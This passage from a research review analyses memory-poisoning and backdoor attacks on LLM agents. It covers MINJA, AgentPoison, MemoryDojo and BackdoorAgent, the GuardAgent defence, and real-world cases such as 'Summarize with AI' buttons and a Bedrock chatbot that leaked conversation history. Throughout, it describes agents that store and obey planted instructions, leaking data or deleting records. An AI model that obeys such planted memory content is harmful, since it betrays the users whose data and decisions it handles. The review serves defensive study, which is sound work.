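| Shopping, Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

MINJA's averages are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. The 76.8% is not comparable with AgentPoison's 62.6%, which measures the attack's final effect. MINJA's figure concerns the agent's reasoning, so it is closer to AgentPoison's rate for the target action. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the agent writes the malicious instruction to memory, which is roughly what Dong and colleagues call injection.

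On queries that did not mention the victim, the health and shopping agents lost less than two points of accuracy on average, but the question-answering agent lost ten. Dong and colleagues suggest the poisoned records crowded out useful ones. When they let this agent retrieve eight records instead of five, the loss shrank to 4.4 points, which fits their explanation.

They also ran the question-answering agent with DeepSeek-R1. Every injection succeeded, and they report an attack success rate of over 90%. They describe this as close to GPT-4's performance, although GPT-4 averaged 68.9% on the same agent. This is another result in which a stronger reasoner was easier to mislead, but it comes from a single agent and only ten victim queries per pair.

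The most important variation is the number of ordinary records in the memory. For three pairs of patients from MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of benign queries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% for the medicines in eICU and above 95% for the shopping agent. Dong and colleagues think MIMIC-III is different because its questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so ordinary records are often the closest match. They conclude that MINJA "remains effective when memory settings or attack conditions vary", which overstates the results for MIMIC-III. The tests stopped at 100 benign queries, a number that a busy hospital could produce in a day.

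### How realistic are the two threat models?

| | AgentPoison | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| Access to memory | Attacker adds records directly | None; the agent writes the records |
| Control of the victim's query | The query must contain the attacker's trigger | None; the query only has to mention the victim term |
| Shared memory | Not needed if the attacker can write to the victim's memory | Needed, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account |

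*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), which presents a rival attack, also treats AgentPoison's access to memory as the stronger assumption. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a company may keep its agent's memory with an outside retrieval service, or that the agent may draw on a source anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker could plausibly reach the question-answering agent through Wikipedia, but could not use it to alter a hospital's records of past tasks. Someone who can write to those records could probably do harm without a backdoor.

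AgentPoison's attacker also needs access to the internals of the embedding model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but found that triggers developed on one embedding model generally worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI. In their threat model, they don't explain how the trigger gets into a victim's query. Either the attacker sends the query or, as in BadChain, something between the user and the agent has to add the trigger.

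With only two poisoned records in its memory, the health agent could meet the strict definition of retrieval only if it retrieved at most two records per query. The same agent retrieved four in the MINJA tests. In that setting, an attacker would need more poisoned records to fill the prompt, or would have to hope that the model followed the poisoned records despite the ordinary ones.

The main question about MINJA is whether users share a memory. Dong and colleagues say many agent frameworks use a shared memory because agents perform better with records from many people. That is reasonable for a hospital department or a company's internal assistant, where the attacker would have to be an insider or use a stolen account. Their consumer example is weaker. They cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as a way for users to share memories, but the setting lets OpenAI train its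 models on people's chats and does not give one user's assistant access to another's memories.

They add that where memories are separate, hijacking an account is still easier than gaining a developer's access to the system. But the attacker then has to break into each victim's account, which removes much of MINJA's appeal. Attackers can also reach memory through what an agent's tools return, and *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests this route.

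MINJA also depends on how an agent decides what to store. The health and question-answering agents in the tests kept every exchange. The shopping agent kept only tasks that the user considered successful, which is a weak safeguard when that user is the attacker.

There is good evidence that outsiders can get real assistants to store a chosen memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies a related attack, reports success in 24 of 25 manual attempts on the web versions of both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Getting the assistant to use the memory later is harder. In the paper's tests of agent actions, assistants retrieved the planted memory for 94% to 98% of queries close to the attacker's goal, but for only 13% to 18% of distant ones.

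### Independent re-tests

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct re-test of MINJA in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, trying 50 wordings of the attack on a health-record agent. When the agent's memory started empty, attack success was 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 57% that Dong and colleagues measured for patients. When the memory started with just six legitimate records, attack success fell to 6.7% and 0%, respectively.

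The six records probably had such a large effect because two of them concerned the victim. Dong and colleagues filled the agents' memories with benign queries unrelated to the victim term, so a later question about the victim had few legitimate records to match. In a working hospital, the memory would usually contain some legitimate records about a patient under treatment. The MIMIC-III decline from 68.9% to 31.1% came only from adding records about other patients, so it may understate the difficulty an attacker would face.

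The re-test was limited to one pair of patients, two small models and two attack queries before each test, where Dong and colleagues used 15. Its agent compared queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, instead of by embeddings. Doubling the attack queries to four made no significant difference, but when the agent also retrieved ten records instead of three, attack success recovered to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. Sunil and colleagues argue that few operators would retrieve so many records, because longer prompts take more time and can distract the model.

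*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a different objection, arguing that this line of work depends on an agent storing the same malicious content hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. That number is too high for the published experiments, since AgentPoison used between 2 and 20 records and MINJA's procedure yields at most 90 per victim. But MINJA's records do repeat the same misleading link, so a memory that merges similar entries could still weaken the attack.

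*MemPoison* (2026) tested AgentPoison and MINJA on several newer memory systems, with agents running on more recent models. Some of these systems select what to keep instead of storing every exchange. Both attacks lost nearly all their effect on some of the systems, including LangMem, but kept a good part of it on others. The paper uses the two attacks as baselines for its own, which was designed to get past selective memories. AgentPoison and MINJA were not designed for that, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular system might do better.

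## Defences and real-world evidence: GuardAgent, later benchmarks and deployed systems

A defence can also check each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out, leaving its memory unchanged. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents a guard agent that does this for other agents.

### How GuardAgent works

An agent's developer gives GuardAgent a set of rules in plain language and a description of the agent, including the format of its logs. For each request, GuardAgent also receives the user's question and the agent's log, which records the agent's reasoning and proposed action.

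In the paper's example, a member of a hospital's administrative staff asks EHRAgent for a patient's laboratory results. The rules bar administrators from the "lab" database. GuardAgent handles the request in five steps:

1. It searches its own memory for past cases whose questions and logs resemble this one, and adds the closest to its prompt as demonstrations.
2. A language model writes a plan: identify the roles in the rules, look up what this user's role may see, list the databases and columns that EHRAgent wants to read, and compare the two.
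3. The model turns the plan into a short Python program, using functions that the developer has supplied.
4. GuardAgent runs the program. If it crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times.
5. The program finds "lab" on EHRAgent's list but not on the administrator's, so GuardAgent denies the request and names the database.

GuardAgent checks requests with a program because a language model that gives its verdict directly may invent exceptions. In one test case, a nurse's question required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses have no access to the diagnosis database. A model working without code added that database to the list nurses can use and allowed the request. A program that compares the required databases with the permitted ones can't make that mistake, although the model that writes it can still misread a rule.

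### Results on two benchmarks

Xiang and colleagues found no existing benchmark for this task and built two. EICU-AC has 316 cases based on intensive-care records. Each pairs a question with one of three roles (physician, nurse or administrator), and in 162 of them the role lacks access to something the answer requires. Mind2Web-SC has 200 tasks for SeeAct, an agent that clicks and types on websites. Each task comes with an invented user profile, and half of the tasks break at least one of six rules, such as the ban on renting a car without a driving licence.

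The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The ranges cover four language models, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Hospital cases | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 98.4–99.1% | 83.5–93.0% |
| Language model judging without code | 92.1–98.4% | 76.5–82.5% |
| Rules written into the agent's own prompt | 65.8–87.9% | 52.5–77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 51.0% |

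Llama Guard, a filter for harmful text such as instructions for violent crime, allowed nearly everything. It was right about half the time only because about half the cases were permissible. Writing the rules into the agent's own prompt also disrupted its ordinary work. With GPT-4, EHRAgent then answered just 3.2% of the permitted hospital questions correctly.

GuardAgent's advantage over a language model that judges without code, which is the fairest comparison, depends on the task. With Llama 3.3, GuardAgent judged only two more of the 316 hospital cases correctly, but 25 more of the 200 web tasks. Explanations were also better with code. With GPT-4 on the hospital cases, GuardAgent caught the violation and named everything off limits in 97.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 67.9% for the model alone.

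Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many violations the guard misses. With GPT-4, GuardAgent was right on 90% of the web tasks, but it approved 20 of the 100 forbidden ones. With Llama 3, it approved 31. GPT-4 had the most trouble with a rule that limits searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the rule and to distracting detail in the requests.

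The GuardAgent paper also reports that GuardAgent left performance on permitted tasks fully intact. But the paper's precision figures imply that GuardAgent blocked 14 of the 100 permitted web tasks with Llama 3.1 and 8 with Llama 3.3.

The test conditions were favourable to GuardAgent. Both benchmarks include only tasks that the underlying agent could already do, and the researchers wrote the first demonstrations in GuardAgent's memory by hand. Without those demonstrations and the supplied functions, GPT-4's accuracy on the hospital cases fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. The paper also does not compare GuardAgent with ordinary database permissions, which could enforce a fixed table of roles and columns without a language model.

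### Can a guard agent stop memory poisoning?

The two benchmarks test compliance with written rules and include neither an attacker nor a poisoned memory. GuardAgent might still stop an attack whose effect breaks a rule. For instance, AgentPoison made the health agent write a delete command, and a rule against deleting patient data should be easy to check.

MINJA is harder to defend against. Dong and colleagues consider guardrails such as GuardAgent "unlikely to prevent MINJA", because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else and the resulting reasoning looks plausible. They did not test this, but their health example supports it. A doctor who is allowed to see two patients' records asks about one patient, and the agent looks up the other, which breaks no access rule. GuardAgent receives both the question and the agent's code, so it could enforce a rule that the patient numbers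 must match, but the developer would have to think of that rule in advance.

Another weakness is that GuardAgent relies on its own memory, and the past cases it retrieves contain users' text. An attacker who got a misleading case into this memory might influence the guard as well as the agent. Hand-written demonstrations reduce the risk, as long as the operator controls what else enters the memory.

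Dong and colleagues tested a screen that used GPT-4o to flag risky-looking queries. With the MIMIC-III patient records, it flagged 123 of 135 attack queries but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. If 10 of a hospital's 1,000 daily queries were attacks, staff would have to review about 680 flagged queries to find nine of them. With the eICU data, the same screen flagged 121 of 135 attacks and only 3 of 50 harmless queries, so staff would have to review about 70. The false alarms may therefore have more to do with the MIMIC-III questions than with screening in general. No filter the researchers examined worked reliably across all their agents.

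Xiang and his co-authors end the paper by advising developers to use separate memories, strong user authentication, secure memory management and better prompt filtering. The advice on memory management is less specific than the rest, and the paper does not test any of the four measures as part of a complete system.

### Storage, retrieval and action

Separate memories give little protection when the poison is in something the victim's own agent reads. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, covers this route. In one example, an email falsely says that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Obeying the email once leaks one invoice, but if the agent stores the instruction as a preference, it may leak every later invoice.

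The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In each run, the researchers added one malicious instruction to the result of one tool call, then let the agent work through the remaining tasks. They tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are for unoptimised instructions in sequences that stayed within one area of work.

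| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks for which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

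The attack failed at different stages in different systems, which a single success rate would not show. Mem0 often failed to store the instruction, probably because it keeps only the facts that a language model extracts from a session. Graphiti nearly always stored it but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent. Even after retrieval, agents using four of the systems obeyed the instruction only about a quarter of the time. These differences matter for defence because a filter on what enters memory would have little bearing on a failure at retrieval, and a guard agent acts only at the last stage.

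The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions using feedback from trial runs, which raised the share of affected runs to between 30% and 71%. With Letta, most of the gain came from more persuasive instructions. The agent obeyed 64% of the time after retrieval, up from 24%, while retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks.

The attack was much weaker in another test that simulated ordinary use. The researchers first filled each memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, then gave the agent tasks from all four areas. Even optimised poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta had stored the instruction in 96% of runs, but its agent never obeyed it in a later task. Sunil and colleagues similarly found in their re-test that a few legitimate records greatly reduced MINJA's success.

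A low rate per task can still be serious, because an attacker may need only one misdirected payment. Memora had the 5.3% rate, but the sequences averaged 22 tasks, and 45% of its runs included at least one affected task.

### Planning, memory and tools compared

The instructions in *MemoryDojo* have no secret trigger. For attacks that do, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, compared three points of entry: the agent's planning, its memory and its tools. They ran seven published attacks, including BadChain and AgentPoison, on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as deleting a database or stopping the car suddenly. The averages by model family were:

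| Models | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the GPT figures as rates of "trigger persistence", but its results section shows that they are attack success rates.

Memory attacks did best in every model family except DeepSeek, but that ranking depends on how much of the memory the attacker controls. The memory figures match those that Feng and colleagues report for a poisoning ratio of 0.2. At a ratio of 0.1, success against the GPT models fell to 53.1%, below the rate for tool attacks, and success against Qwen fell to 33.3%, below the rates for both other types of attack. Chen and colleagues poisoned less than 0.3% of the records in their AgentPoison tests, far less than a fifth.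 The three memory attacks also require inside knowledge of the system, unlike BadChain.

Across five open models, BadChain succeeded at least 92% of the time on the driving agent but at most 22% on the question-answering and coding agents. Feng and colleagues explain that small errors grow in driving because each bad decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. Even without an attack, the driving agents completed only 41% to 54% of their tasks with these models, so some ordinary failures may have counted as successes for the attacker.

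Task accuracy was again a poor warning sign of an attack. AgentPoison succeeded 88% of the time against a coding agent running on Qwen2.5. The agent's accuracy on the same attacked tasks was 75.9%, compared with 78.5% normally. The models that did best on clean tasks were not consistently harder to attack. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not capture the variety of real agents, or attackers who adapt to a defence.

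### Memory poisoning in deployed products

Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting memory poisoning outside the laboratory, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, some of them in health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves. Any website can add such a button using free software.

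These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the message or how many people received a skewed recommendation because of it. Its researchers say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Their story of a finance chief who commits millions to a recommended supplier is hypothetical.

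The method avoids the main difficulty with MINJA. The attacker needs neither a shared memory nor a stolen account, because the victim's click delivers the prompt to the victim's own assistant. But the result is easier to discover, because users can view and delete what most assistants have stored, and Microsoft advises people to check. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant also filters known attack patterns and separates a user's instructions from outside content.

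Security researchers have demonstrated more harmful effects on systems that they set up themselves. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes an attack on a travel chatbot that the team built on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. When the chatbot read a malicious web page, hidden instructions on the page ended up in the summary that the service saves after each session. In later sessions, the chatbot followed these instructions and sent the user's conversation history to the attacker. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only one person.

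Unit 42 ran this demonstration with Bedrock's Guardrails, an optional set of filters, switched off. Amazon replied that turning them on with the setting for prompt attacks gives effective protection. The demonstration didn't test that claim, but it shows what may happen when a developer leaves the filters off. Unit 42 says it found no flaw specific to Bedrock and recommends several layers of defence, including access control, logging and continuous monitoring.

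The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (July 2026) reported that researchers had planted false memories in an agent by sending emails from their own account to a test inbox connected to it. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions without telling the user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that succeeded in most tests on two agent systems. Both reports describe experiments, with no known victims.

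In all of these cases, the attacker wants the planted memory to influence every later conversation to which it is relevant, whereas the backdoors in BadChain and AgentPoison rely on a trigger. The company promotions are most like MINJA, since an ordinary question on the right subject is enough to retrieve the stored record.

The Next Web also reports a case in which the poison was in a model's weights. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep trained a freely downloadable model on ten poisoned examples, which took about an hour and cost less than £75. The model then wrote code with a security hole, even in answers to prompts it had never seen. The article calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. This was also a researchers' test, but anyone who downloaded such a model would face the problem that Xiang's early detectors address.
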